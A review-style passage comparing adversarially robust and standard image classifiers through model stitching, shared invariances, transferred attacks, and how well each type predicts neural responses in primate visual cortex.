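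If the stitched network performs as well as the originals, the late layers of one network can use the representation of the other. Unlike CKA, stitching lets the experimenter choose how to measure performance. For example, two representations might be interchangeable for classifying ordinary photographs but not attacked ones.

This choice is central to *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023). Balogh and Jelasity mainly used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They could cut each network after any of eight blocks. Their two main robust networks classified 84.6% and 80.2% of unaltered test images correctly, and 56.7% and 52.1% under attack with an L∞ budget of 8. The two standard networks scored 90.7% and 93.7% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

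Balogh and Jelasity first trained T for accuracy on unaltered images. Every combination of robust and standard networks worked, wherever the cut was made. Accuracy was between that of the two original networks or, when both were robust, sometimes higher than either. Robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) was much easier to lose, and even two robust networks lost it when joined in the first half. The same thing happened when the researchers cut a robust network and joined it to itself. Training one affine layer without attacks is therefore enough to undo much of a network's robustness, so this version of the test can't show whether two robust networks match.

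They therefore trained T adversarially, either on attacked images only or on an equal mix of attacked and unaltered ones.

| Early layers | Late layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | Keeps both accuracy and robust accuracy |
| Standard | Robust | Keeps some robustness if only the first few layers are standard, and none from the middle onwards |
| Robust | Standard | Fails in the first half, but keeps both kinds of accuracy near the output |
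| Standard | Standard | Gains no robustness |

When the halves did not match and training used only attacked images, the stitched network put most images into a single class. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same one gives 10% accuracy under any attack, so a robust accuracy slightly above zero can mean that the stitching failed. Balogh and Jelasity found the same pattern in three other architectures and on three other datasets, but ran each of those experiments only once.

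Two robust networks are thus interchangeable in a way that a robust and a standard network generally are not. But the two networks in each pair had the same architecture, so the experiment does not test the modified universality hypothesis across different architectures.

### Why the last layers are interchangeable

The exception in the table is surprising because a standard network isn't robust, yet its last few layers can replace those of a robust one. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this happens because every classifier clusters images by class as they near the output. With hundreds of units and only ten clusters, an affine map can nearly always move each cluster to a position that the late layers classify correctly. If the robust early layers already place an attacked image in the right cluster, the late layers only have to identify that cluster, which they can do with or without adversarial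 training.

They tested this explanation by joining networks trained on different tasks. One classified the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, and the other classified digits in photographs of house numbers. Both tasks have ten classes. The last layers were again interchangeable, and the stitched network kept the accuracy of the front network on its own task. Late layers trained on digits can hardly contain features of animals, so the networks must share something more abstract near the output.

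In another check, they replaced the last two blocks of a robust network with those of a standard one, then searched for images that gave the hybrid the same final representation as a given picture. The images they found resembled the picture, as they do for a complete robust network but not for a standard one. The standard blocks had evidently preserved the detail that the robust early layers passed on.

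Successful stitching near the output is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same features. The same concern applies to the similarity scores from Jones and colleagues and from Klabunde and colleagues. Both groups compared networks at the last layer before the output, where clustering by class would be enough to raise the scores on ordinary photographs. Balogh and Jelasity found robust and standard networks hardest to match in the middle layers, after the early processing but before the clusters form.

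### When stitching succeeds for the wrong reason

A year later, Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found a serious flaw in training the stitching layer on labels, as they and most others had done. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they looked for the layer of the same network that could best replace it. The right answer is the layer itself, which CKA identified every time. Stitching trained on labels identified it in only 64% of cases for the ResNets and 24% for the transformers.

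This happened because T can raise accuracy by producing activations unlike any that the late layers normally receive. Those layers still assign them to the right class, much as a network can assign an adversarial image to a class it does not resemble. For most pairs of layers, a detector trained on the network's normal activations could distinguish them from T's output almost perfectly. An alternative called direct matching avoided the problem by ignoring the labels and fitting T so that its output is as close as possible to the end network's own activations. It identified every layer correctly within a network.

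The flaw weakens some of the 2023 results more than others. If T fails even with this much freedom, the two representations are probably incompatible, and Balogh and Jelasity still recommend the method as evidence of dissimilarity. The mismatch between robust and standard networks in the middle layers therefore still holds. The success with two robust networks is less certain, but training T evidently does not always produce robustness, since the same training failed for most other combinations.

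Stitching in one direction is also not enough to show that two representations are similar. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that one representation can often predict a second even when the second has lost too much information to reconstruct the first. The 2023 study stitched robust and standard networks in both directions, and the results differed by direction.

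### Images that one network represents alike

Two networks can be compatible and still differ in which changes to an image they disregard. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* measures this with inverted images. Let X be a set of photographs, and let X′ be their inverted images for network m₁, optimized from random noise instead of from other photographs. The score for a second network, m₂, is

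STIR(m₂ | m₁) = average over several sets X′ of CKA( m₂(X), m₂(X′) )

Jones and colleagues compared two networks' responses to the inverted images, whereas this measure compares m₂'s responses to the inverted images with its responses to the original photographs. A score near 1 means that replacing the photographs with images that m₁ represents alike makes little difference to m₂.

Plain CKA cannot measure shared invariances because it uses only the networks' responses to a fixed set of photographs, not how either network would respond if those photographs were changed. It is also symmetric, whereas the sharing of invariances is not. For example, a network that gives the same output for every image ignores every change that any other network ignores, but the reverse is not true.

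For pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Nanda and colleagues obtained these scores in 2022, with an L2 budget of 1 for the robust networks:

| Pair | CKA on ordinary images | Shared invariance in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard networks | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 |
| Two robust networks | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| One robust, one standard | 0.54 | 0.51 with images from the robust network, 0.41 with images from the standard one |

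The two standard networks are slightly more alike than the two robust ones by CKA, but much less alike by the shared-invariance score. The networks' predictions on the inverted images support the shared-invariance result. The robust networks assigned about 90% of these images to the same class, while the standard networks agreed on 52% in one direction and 35% in the other.

The difference between the scores in the two directions also shows which network is more robust. Nanda and colleagues compared a fully trained robust network, which classified 51.5% of attacked images correctly, with a network trained against a weaker, one-step attack, which classified 34.6% correctly. The score was 0.93 with images from the more robust network and 0.86 with images from the other, while CKA was 0.89 in both directions.

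Adversarial training also raised the scores between different architectures (two sizes of ResNet and two of VGG). With standard training, the ResNets shared many invariances with each other but fewer with the VGG networks. Two standard networks with different initial weights shared fewer invariances in later layers than in early ones, while two robust networks shared nearly as many in later layers as in early ones. These results support the modified universality hypothesis better than stitching does, because they cover different architectures and do not depend on a trained layer.

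The method of adversarial training made a large difference, however. Nanda and colleagues trained the same architecture with ordinary adversarial training, with TRADES, which penalizes any difference between a network's outputs for the original and the perturbed image, and with MART. The three networks had similar accuracy and robustness, but the scores between them were mostly around 0.5, although ordinary adversarial training and TRADES gave networks somewhat closer to each other. Robustness alone therefore doesn't determine which changes to an image a network learns to disregard. The two main robust networks that Balogh and Jelasity stitched together also came from different training methods. Their compatibility doesn't contradict this result, because stitching on ordinary or attacked photographs doesn't test images that one network represents alike and the other represents differently.

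High scores also depend on how the experimenter chooses X′, because the usual search settles on an arbitrary one of many suitable images. When Nanda and colleagues instead searched for the images that m₂ would represent most differently from the originals, the score fell below 0.1 even for two robust networks. The high scores therefore apply to typical inverted images, and one robust network can still represent two images similarly when another represents them very differently.

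### Stitching with inverted images

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, combined the two tests to address another weakness of stitching. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose color indicated the class. The network did little better than chance on ordinary images, so it must have relied almost entirely on the pixel. In the deeper layers, it could still be stitched successfully to a network trained on ordinary images. Smith and colleagues had reported the same problem in 2025 for stitching layers trained on labels, and Athanasiadis and colleagues also found it with direct matching. The stitching succeeds because T only has to turn the color that indicates "cat" into activations that lead the end network to output "cat".

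The remedy is to train T on images inverted through the front network, with the end network's response to those images as the target. An image inverted through the pixel network needs only the right pixel and can otherwise remain noise. The end network's response to this noise is unrelated to cats, so T learns to connect the "cat" pixel with an irrelevant response. On test images, agreement between the stitched network and the end network therefore fell to chance, as it should for networks that rely on different features.

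Athanasiadis and colleagues applied this test to two robust and two standard ResNet-18 networks in every combination. Ordinary stitching had suggested that robust and standard networks were compatible on unaltered images, but the new test revealed a mismatch. Pairs of robust networks consistently agreed more than any other pairs. Robust networks also agreed more than standard ones with VGG-16 and vision transformers, and on ImageNet100.

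This is the best recent confirmation of the older results, since it removes the most obvious way for stitching to succeed by accident. It is not conclusive because, as Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check the test against. The two robust networks in the main experiments also differed only in their initial weights. It is less clear whether robust networks with different architectures or training methods would pass, and the low scores between training methods in 2022 are a reason for doubt.

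### Attacks that transfer

Transferred attacks test whether the same small change to an image has the same effect on two networks. They require only a network's output, whereas stitching and shared invariances require access to its internal layers. An experimenter computes a perturbation for one network, the source, and applies it to another. If the second network also makes an error, the two share some weakness. If the attack aimed at a particular wrong class and the second network outputs that class, this is stronger evidence of similarity, because both networks must then rely on the changed features and use them in a similar way.

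Hwang and colleagues score the similarity of two networks by how well attacks transfer between them. They take images that both networks classify correctly, add perturbations computed for one network, and find the percentage that the other misclassifies. They then average the percentages for the two directions and take the natural logarithm. Two identical standard networks score about 4.6, the logarithm of 100, because nearly every attack succeeds on the network it was computed for. ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 4.23 if they differed only in their initial weights and 3.27 if their training methods differed. Five adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.15. Hwang and colleagues conclude that different methods of adversarial training make about as much difference as different methods of ordinary training.

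They overlook that even identical robust networks cannot reach 4.6. Under attack, the accuracy of the better of the two main robust networks in the 2023 stitching experiments fell from 84.6% to 56.7%, so the attack succeeded on only a third of the images the network had classified correctly. Two copies of it would score only about 3.5, the logarithm of 33. If the five networks had a similar maximum, a score of 3.15 would indicate considerable similarity. Transfer scores for robust and standard networks are therefore not directly comparable.

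In 2021, Springer and colleagues avoided this difficulty by varying only the source network and attacking the same standard networks each time. The sources were ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different L2 budgets, and the perturbations had an L∞ norm of at most 16. The table shows the percentage of images that each attacked network assigned to the chosen wrong class under the most effective of the attacks they compared.

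| Attacked network | Standard source | Source budget 0.1 | Source budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Vision transformer | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Making the source slightly robust greatly improved transfer, even to networks with a very different architecture or training objective. To find out whether this involved many features or just a few vulnerable ones, Springer and colleagues also ran image inversion on the source within the same L∞ limit, then measured how similarly the other network represented the altered image and its target. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity (1 for activations that point in the same direction) rose from 0.33 with a standard source to 0.53 with a budget of 0.1, then fell back to 0.33 with a budget of 5. Similarity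 also rose and then fell for the other networks, though it peaked at larger budgets for transformers. Slightly robust networks therefore seem to share many features with every standard network tested.

Springer and colleagues also infer that standard networks may share few features with one another, but this doesn't follow. As with inverted images, an attack may work through the few features that two networks don't share, such as a faint texture that only one of them uses. A slightly robust source network doesn't use such textures, so an attack on it has to change more robust features, such as fur, and this affects both standard networks. The poor transfer between standard networks shows that their most fragile features differ, but they may share the more robust ones. If so, removing non-robust features would make the networks more alike.

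The fall at larger budgets seems to conflict with the finding of Jones and colleagues that a network becomes more similar to standard networks as its robustness increases. Springer and colleagues suggest that strongly robust networks do not use many of the features that standard networks use, so an attack on them leaves those features unchanged. The limit on the perturbation may also contribute, because a perturbation of fixed size can move the representation of a more robust source less far towards the target, which leaves less to transfer. Ordinary image inversion has no such limit. Repeating the 2021 experiment with perturbations large enough to bring every source equally close to its target would show how much of the fall the features themselves explain.

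## Robust networks and early visual cortex

The claim that robust networks are more like brains is easiest to examine in primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each neuron there responds mostly to edges and gratings in a small part of the visual field.

In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023) looked at networks on Brain-Score, a public platform that tests models against neural recordings. Networks that were more accurate at recognising objects in ImageNet did not tend to be better at predicting the responses of neurons in V1 or in the next area, V2. The deep networks that best predicted both areas seemed to be adversarially trained.

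### Predicting V1 neurons

In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) asked what robust networks have in common with V1. Their main comparison used standard and robust versions of two architectures trained on ImageNet. The robust ResNet-50 had an L2 budget of 3. The robust ResNet-18 had an L∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, a sixteenth of the budget in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier.

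The neural data came from an earlier experiment by Cadena and colleagues. Two macaques saw 1,450 natural images and 5,800 synthetic ones with similar statistics, each for 60 milliseconds, while an electrode array recorded spikes. Kong and colleagues used recordings from 166 neurons for the 6,250 images with enough repeats.

Kong and colleagues fitted encoding models by partial least squares. Unlike ridge regression, this method finds the combinations of units that vary most closely with the neurons' responses and predicts from a few of them, here 25. They fitted each model on 75% of the images and tested it on the rest, over 20 random splits. They then divided the correlation between predicted and measured responses by the square root of the neuron's reliability across repeats. This correction is large. At the median reliability of 0.428, it raises a correlation of 0.4 to 0.61.

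The robust version predicted V1 better than the standard version in both architectures (p < 0.01). Predictivity rose as the L2 perturbation budget increased from zero to about 0.5, then levelled off.

For this test, Kong and colleagues cropped each image, shrank it to 40 by 40 pixels and placed it in a blank frame, usually 224 pixels wide, so that it filled about 3% of the frame. This is reasonable for neurons that respond to only a small patch of the visual field, but it means the scores reflect responses to local patterns rather than whole scenes.

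### The eigenspectrum

The eigenspectrum of a representation is the list of variances along its principal directions, from the largest to the smallest. It often follows a power law, at least roughly:

λₙ ∝ n^(−α)

where λₙ is the variance along the nth direction. If α is 1, the hundredth direction has a hundredth of the variance of the first. If α is 0.5, it has a tenth.

Carsen Stringer and colleagues worked out in 2019 why the exponent matters for robustness. The early directions follow coarse properties of the image and the later ones follow fine detail, which a tiny change can alter completely. For example, moving an image by two pixels reverses the response to stripes that repeat every four pixels, but barely affects the response to stripes that repeat every hundred. The overall effect depends on the share of the total variance in the fine directions. With 10,000 directions, those after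 the first hundred have 91% of the variance if α is 0.5, 47% if α is 1, and 7% if α is 1.5.

If the exponent is above 1, the variances add up to a finite total however many directions there are, so the share left for very fine detail shrinks towards zero. If it is 1 or below, the total grows without limit as directions are added. A large enough population would then have nearly all its variance in arbitrarily fine detail, so a minute change to the image could change nearly the whole response.

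Stringer and colleagues had found an exponent close to 1 in mouse V1, using about 10,000 neurons. Kong and colleagues also found an exponent close to 1, and not below it, in macaque V1, although their 166 neurons are too few to be sure of the exact value. They took the directions from half of the trials and counted only variance that recurred in the other half, which keeps noise out of the estimate.

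The networks' exponents were much lower than 1. Robust networks had higher exponents than standard ones across the layers, but the difference was small compared with the gap between either and V1. The exponents were still below V1's when Kong and colleagues showed the networks the monkeys' natural images and sampled 166 units, so differences in images and number of units don't fully explain the gap.

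A steep eigenspectrum does not guarantee robustness, though. The average of the 1,000 weak coordinates in the earlier example is a single number, so its eigenspectrum is as steep as possible, yet an L∞ attack easily reversed it. The eigenspectrum describes how responses vary across natural images, while an attack searches for the worst change to one image, which may be nothing like the difference between two photographs.

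As expected, the exponent predicts robustness poorly when architectures differ. Across 40 networks, its correlation with accuracy under attack was 0.36. The correlation fell to 0.16, which is not significant, when Kong and colleagues used ridge regression to choose the layer most like V1. Within a single architecture, the robust version still usually had the higher exponent.

Changing the exponent directly is a better test. Kong and colleagues cite work by Nassar and colleagues, who penalised networks for departing from an exponent of 1 and made them more robust, but only on handwritten digits. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) used the same argument to explain why networks trained in the ordinary way were less robust than those trained layer by layer. In that account, the ordinary networks' variance fell more slowly over part of the spectrum.

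### Preferred spatial frequency

If fine detail accounts for so much of the variance in standard networks, many of their units should respond best to fine patterns. Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is, in cycles of light and dark per degree of visual angle. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) explains that the visual system detects gratings with parallel filters, each tuned to a band of frequencies.

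Kong and colleagues measured the networks' frequency preferences with gratings, much as physiologists do with neurons. They presented 1,000 gratings with soft edges, covering ten frequencies, ten orientations and ten phases, and used responses from the layer that best predicted V1. A unit's preferred frequency was the one that produced its highest average response. They compared these preferences with a published survey of 101 V1 cells that respond to the centre of gaze. Of these cells, 76 preferred frequencies between 1.4 and 5.6 cycles per degree, and only four preferred frequencies above 8.

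The score for a network is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of preferred spatial frequency for its units and for V1 cells. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.763, which means that the share of units tuned below some frequency differed from the share of V1 cells by about 24 percentage points. The robust version scored 0.817, a gap of 18 points. For ResNet-18 the scores were 0.771 and 0.790, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of almost 0.04 across simulated experiments of 150 units each. The robust networks had more units tuned to middle frequencies, around 3 cycles per degree, but they still had many at the top of the range, where V1 has few.

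These scores depend on how many degrees of visual angle a network's input is assumed to cover. Kong and colleagues followed Cadena and colleagues in using 6.4 degrees. Doubling that would halve every preferred frequency in the networks and could change which network looks more like V1.

Adversarial training would shift a network towards coarse structure because fine patterns in photographs usually have much less contrast than coarse ones. A small perturbation can therefore reverse the fine patterns, just as it can reverse the weak coordinates in the earlier example.

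### Robustness or coarse structure?

Robust networks may predict V1 better only because they use coarser features. If so, any other training that favours coarse features should improve V1 prediction just as much, whether or not it makes the network robust.

The 40 networks comprised 26 standard networks and 14 that Kong and colleagues classed as robust, most of them adversarially trained. The researchers measured robustness as accuracy under very small attacks, in one case with an L∞ norm of at most 1/1020 of the pixel range, because larger attacks would have reduced most of the networks to chance accuracy.

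| Correlation over 40 networks | Partial least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack and V1 predictivity | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy under attack and frequency score | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Frequency score and V1 predictivity | 0.66 | 0.57 |

From these three correlations one can calculate how strongly robustness (A) and predictivity (P) are related once the frequency score (S) is held constant:

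r(A, P given S) = (r_AP − r_AS · r_SP) / √((1 − r_AS²)(1 − r_SP²))

The result is 0.65 with partial least squares and 0.53 with ridge regression, so the frequency score accounts for some, but not most, of the relationship between robustness and V1 predictivity.

The correlations and this calculation are weak evidence because the 40 networks fall into two groups, adversarially trained and standard. Any consistent difference between the groups would produce a correlation, even if robustness made no difference within either one. The frequency score also records only where a unit's response peaks, not how wide a range of frequencies it responds to, so some of what remains could still come from coarse features.

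### Training on blurred images

Changing the spatial frequencies a network uses, without any adversarial attack, is more informative. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) did this by blurring the ImageNet images used to train eight convolutional architectures. They trained each architecture in three ways. Standard networks saw only clear images. For weak blur, 69.4% of the images were clear, and the rest were blurred by amounts estimated from measurements of people doing everyday tasks. For strong blur, a fifth of the images were clear, and the rest had one of four levels of blur, up to a standard deviation of 8 pixels.

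Blur had the expected effect on tuning. Standard networks preferred the highest frequencies, weakly blurred training gave intermediate ones, and strongly blurred training the lowest. It also improved the match to early visual cortex:

- On the Brain-Score recordings from macaques, strong blur improved the prediction of V1 neurons (p = 0.005), and both kinds of blur improved the prediction of V2. Neither made a difference in V4 or IT.
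- On a second set of V1 recordings, with thousands of natural and synthetic images, both kinds of blur improved prediction.
- In brain scans of ten people, networks trained on blur were closer to V1 through V4 in which pictures they represented as similar.

The monkeys had seen only clear images, so the blur-trained networks' improvement can't be explained by testing them on the kind of image they were trained on. In the human scans, people also viewed pictures containing only fine detail. Early visual areas responded similarly to these pictures whatever the object, while standard networks responded very differently to different objects. The blur-trained networks' responses differed less between objects, which made them more like those of early visual areas.

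Their robustness to attack, however, remained low. Under an L2 attack with a budget of 1, accuracy was 4.5% for standard networks, 7.1% after weak blur and 12.0% after strong blur. Under an L∞ attack about the size Kong and colleagues used, strong blur raised accuracy from 13.6% to 19.6%. A network can therefore become a better model of V1 and still misclassify most images under attack.

This makes the coarse-structure explanation more plausible but doesn't show that it is complete. Blur did increase robustness a little, and Jang and Tong did not compare their networks with adversarially trained ones, so it is unclear whether blur improves V1 predictions as much as adversarial training does. An experiment could settle this by training some networks on blurred images and others of the same architecture on adversarial attacks until their units prefer the same frequencies, then comparing how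 well they predict V1. If the adversarially trained networks still did better, something other than preferred frequency would be responsible.

The converse, that coarse features make a network robust, looks doubtful. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) found no robustness benefit from altering spatial-frequency tuning, and describes a frequency bias as "one partial property of brain-like representations". It notes that attacks can also succeed with low-frequency perturbations. The null result could also mean that the networks need built-in constraints to reproduce the tuning of real neurons faithfully.

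Jang and Tong prefer blur to adversarial training as an explanation of human vision because people encounter blur in everyday life but do not encounter adversarial perturbations. Objects outside the centre of gaze appear at low resolution, and objects nearer or farther than the point of focus are blurred. In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Tong and Jang (2026) argue more generally that human vision is robust because people learn from frequent encounters with difficult viewing conditions, and that networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust and more like people. They suggest that blur increases sensitivity to overall shape and reduces reliance on local texture. They also conjecture that networks would benefit from information about the three-dimensional shape of objects and scenes.

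The evidence for blur is mixed. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found that training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images made networks tolerate blur about as people do, but improved their recognition of global shape only slightly, if at all. The networks also did not combine fine and coarse information as human visual cortex does. When Jang and Tong trained three vision transformers on blur, the models' match to human brain scans tended to improve, but their predictions of single neurons in macaques did not. Blur-trained networks also have low accuracy under attack, so if people are robust to adversarial perturbations because of what they have seen, blur can be only a small part of the reason.

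### A model of V2 trained layer by layer

Parthasarathy and colleagues improved the match to early visual cortex without attacks and without relying on blur. They argue that training a whole network for one final output leaves its early layers too free, so they trained the first two layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, separately and without labels. Each layer receives two altered versions of an image patch and minimises

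Σᵢ (1 − cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ²

where cᵢⱼ is the correlation between output i for one version and output j for the other. The first term makes each output respond alike to both versions, and the second stops different outputs from duplicating one another. The patches are twice as wide for the second layer as for the first, and the distortions are stronger, because neurons in V2 respond to a region about twice as wide as neurons in V1 do.

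To measure object recognition, Parthasarathy and colleagues froze these two layers and trained the rest of AlexNet on labeled images. The altered images in the table include noise, filtering, silhouettes and sketches.

| Training of AlexNet | V2 variance explained | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.3% | 59.0% | 44.3% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 3 | 39.7% | 39.9% | 39.1% |
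| Layer by layer | 41.7% | 52.7% | 49.2% |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Parthasarathy and colleagues' network is 6 points less accurate than the standard one, a much smaller loss than the 19 points from adversarial training. They say that their network's better match to cortex, unlike that of adversarial training, does not come with worse recognition, but this is true only on altered images.

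In V2, the layerwise network's overall advantage over the adversarially trained network is only 2 points, and the adversarially trained network predicted 40% of the 103 neurons better. Parthasarathy and colleagues ranked the neurons by how well a hand-built model of V1 explained them. Both networks outperformed every other model on the quarter most like V1 neurons, but the adversarially trained network was about 5 points behind the layerwise one on the quarter least like them. Most of the improvement from adversarial training in V2 therefore comes from better predicting neurons that behave like those in V1.

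It adds little for the property that distinguishes V2. Neurons there typically respond more strongly to a natural texture than to noise with the same spatial frequencies, which V1 neurons do not. Parthasarathy and colleagues measured this as

(texture response − noise response) / (texture response + noise response)

and ranked 15 families of texture by its average over neurons. The layerwise model's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with that of the real neurons. For the adversarially trained and standard networks, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.58. Since the noise has the same frequencies as the texture, a shift towards coarser patterns would not be expected to help here.

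The first layer of the layerwise model predicted V1 about as well as the adversarially trained network did, and both had learned more low-frequency filters than the standard network. A network trained on noise from an adversarially chosen distribution, instead of perturbations computed for each image, also did about as well. Hand-built models of V1 outperformed all of these networks. Blur alone is unlikely to explain the layerwise result, because a network with the same two layers, trained layer by layer with more conventional distortions that included blur, predicted V2 worse than the standard network. The layerwise model shows that a good match to V1 and V2 does not require adversarial training, but Parthasarathy and colleagues do not report its accuracy under adversarial attack, so their results do not show whether a good match requires robustness.

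## Robust networks and higher visual cortex under natural images

After V2, the visual pathway continues through V4 to IT, where responses depend more on which object is in view and less on local edges. Studies comparing robust networks with these later stages on natural or nearly natural images have given conflicting results. Robust networks predict the responses of V4 neurons better than standard networks do, and their activations are easier to decode from human brain scans. But they seem no closer than standard ones to monkeys in how they distinguish object categories.

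### Predicting neurons in V4

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, compared 38 networks to test whether those that handle unfamiliar kinds of images well are also better models of neurons. Twelve were adversarially trained ResNet-50s, ten with L2 budgets between 0.01 and 5 and two with L∞ budgets. The other 26 differed in architecture, training method or training images.

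The recordings came from an earlier experiment on V4 in three macaques. The monkeys saw 640 naturalistic grayscale images, each showing a computer model of an object at a random position, size and angle in front of an unrelated photograph. They also saw abstract synthetic images that the earlier experimenters had optimized using AlexNet to make particular neurons fire strongly. Ren and Bashivan kept only neurons that responded consistently to repeats of the same image, which left 224 for the naturalistic images and 145 for the synthetic ones.

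They fitted encoding models by partial least squares on the naturalistic images alone, using whichever layer best predicted each neuron. They then tested how well the same fitted models predicted responses to the synthetic images, which are very different. Across the 38 networks, the typical correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.68 to 0.84 for naturalistic images and 0.35 to 0.61 for synthetic ones.

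Ren and Bashivan measured how accurately the networks recognised objects in ordinary ImageNet photographs, unusually difficult photographs, sketches, paintings and other renditions, and photographs degraded by noise, blur or weather. None of these accuracies correlated significantly with neural predictivity on either naturalistic or synthetic images. For ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the p-values were 0.46 on naturalistic images and 0.07 on synthetic ones. Accuracy under adversarial attack was the only measure that correlated significantly with predictivity on naturalistic images, but it did not do so on synthetic images.

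The correlation came mainly from attacks with small budgets, probably because larger budgets reduce the standard networks' accuracy so much that it can't be used to rank them, as in the V1 study by Kong and colleagues.

Adversarial training may still have made a difference on synthetic images despite the missing correlation, because the five networks that best predicted responses to those images were all adversarially trained. If training method did not affect the ranking, the chance of this would be about 1 in 630, but that figure overstates the evidence because the twelve robust networks share an architecture and are likely to rank close together. A correlation can miss such a pattern if the most robust networks are not the best models. Ren and Bashivan found that this was the case, with predictivity highest in networks trained at intermediate L2 budgets and lower at both ends. In V1, Kong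 and colleagues had found that predictivity levelled off instead.

Ren and Bashivan also compared how well the standard ResNet-50 and one adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 0.25 predicted each neuron's responses. The adversarially trained network predicted nearly all neurons better on naturalistic images, by a similar amount for each. On synthetic images, it predicted most neurons better, but the improvement was far larger for some than for others.

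A preference for coarse patterns may explain less of this improvement than of the improvement in V1. Training on blurred images helped Jang and Tong's networks predict V1 and V2 but made no difference in V4. However, they used different V4 recordings, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Naturalistic images are also a rather easy test for models. For many neurons, the first layer of a standard ResNet-50 predicted responses to these images almost as well as its best layer, even though the first layer detects little more than edges and colors. When Ren and Bashivan picked models that predicted the same neuron's responses equally well, to within two percentage points, those models often predicted that different images would excite it.

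### Measuring agreement on categories

An encoding model's score improves when it predicts any part of a neuron's response, including parts that are useless for recognising the object. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) introduced a measure that counts only what separates one category from another.

The idea comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that an observer choosing between two categories reduces each image to one number, the decision variable, and chooses according to whether it exceeds a criterion. Two observers can be equally accurate but unsure about different images. If they are unsure about the same images, their decision variables correlate.

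Nobody can observe a monkey's decision variable directly, and these monkeys weren't choosing anything, only looking. Qian and colleagues therefore inferred it from the neural responses, and did the same with the activations of each network. For two categories, such as cars and chairs, the procedure is:

1. Reduce the representation of the images to its 25 main directions of variation, so that a monkey with 100 recorded neurons and a network with millions of units have the same number of dimensions.
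2. Find the direction w that best separates the two categories. Linear discriminant analysis gives w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean representations of the two categories and Σ is the covariance within them.
3. Compute the decision variable d = w · x for each image, where x is its representation.
4. Correlate the decision variables of the two observers over the images of one category.
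5. Repeat for the other category and for every other pair of categories, then take the average.

Step 4 correlates values within one category at a time because any two observers who can tell cars from chairs will give cars higher values than chairs, and that difference alone would produce a high correlation across both categories. A correlation within the cars means that the two observers tend to agree on which cars look more like chairs.

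Noise lowers the measured correlation. Suppose each measured decision variable is the sum of a true signal s and independent noise e. If the signals of observers A and B have a correlation of ρ, the measured correlation is

r = ρ √(R_A R_B), where R_A = var(s_A) / (var(s_A) + var(e_A))

and R_B is defined in the same way. R is the observer's reliability, the share of the variance that is signal. To estimate it, Qian and colleagues split the observer's neurons or units into two halves, derived a decision variable from each half, and correlated the two. They also correlated each half of A with each half of B and took the geometric mean of the four results, r_cross. The corrected value is then

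ρ = r_cross / √(R_A R_B)

If r_cross is 0.3 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.72, the denominator is 0.6 and the corrected correlation is 0.5.

A trained network responds identically every time it receives the same image, so its two halves disagree only because different units carry different information. "Noise" is therefore a slightly odd name for what the correction removes from a network. The correction discounts anything that only one half carries, so the result compares the signals that are spread widely through each system.

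### Robust networks agree with each other but not with monkeys

Qian and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques, with 100 neurons from each animal. The 3,200 images were again rendered objects on natural backgrounds, with 400 images in each of eight categories. For networks, they used the last layer before the output. They compared 43 standard networks trained on ImageNet with a set of robust ones from RobustBench, a public benchmark of adversarial robustness. (The text gives the number of robust networks as nine, but the appendix lists ten.)

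| Observers | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and standard networks | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| Monkeys and robust networks | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| Monkeys and networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| Pairs of robust networks | 0.69 ± 0.09 |

The last row supports the claim that robust networks resemble one another. The robust set includes convolutional networks and vision transformers, and pairs of these networks agreed more closely on average than the two monkeys did. Qian and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks converge on a common solution despite their different architectures, as the modified universality hypothesis predicts.

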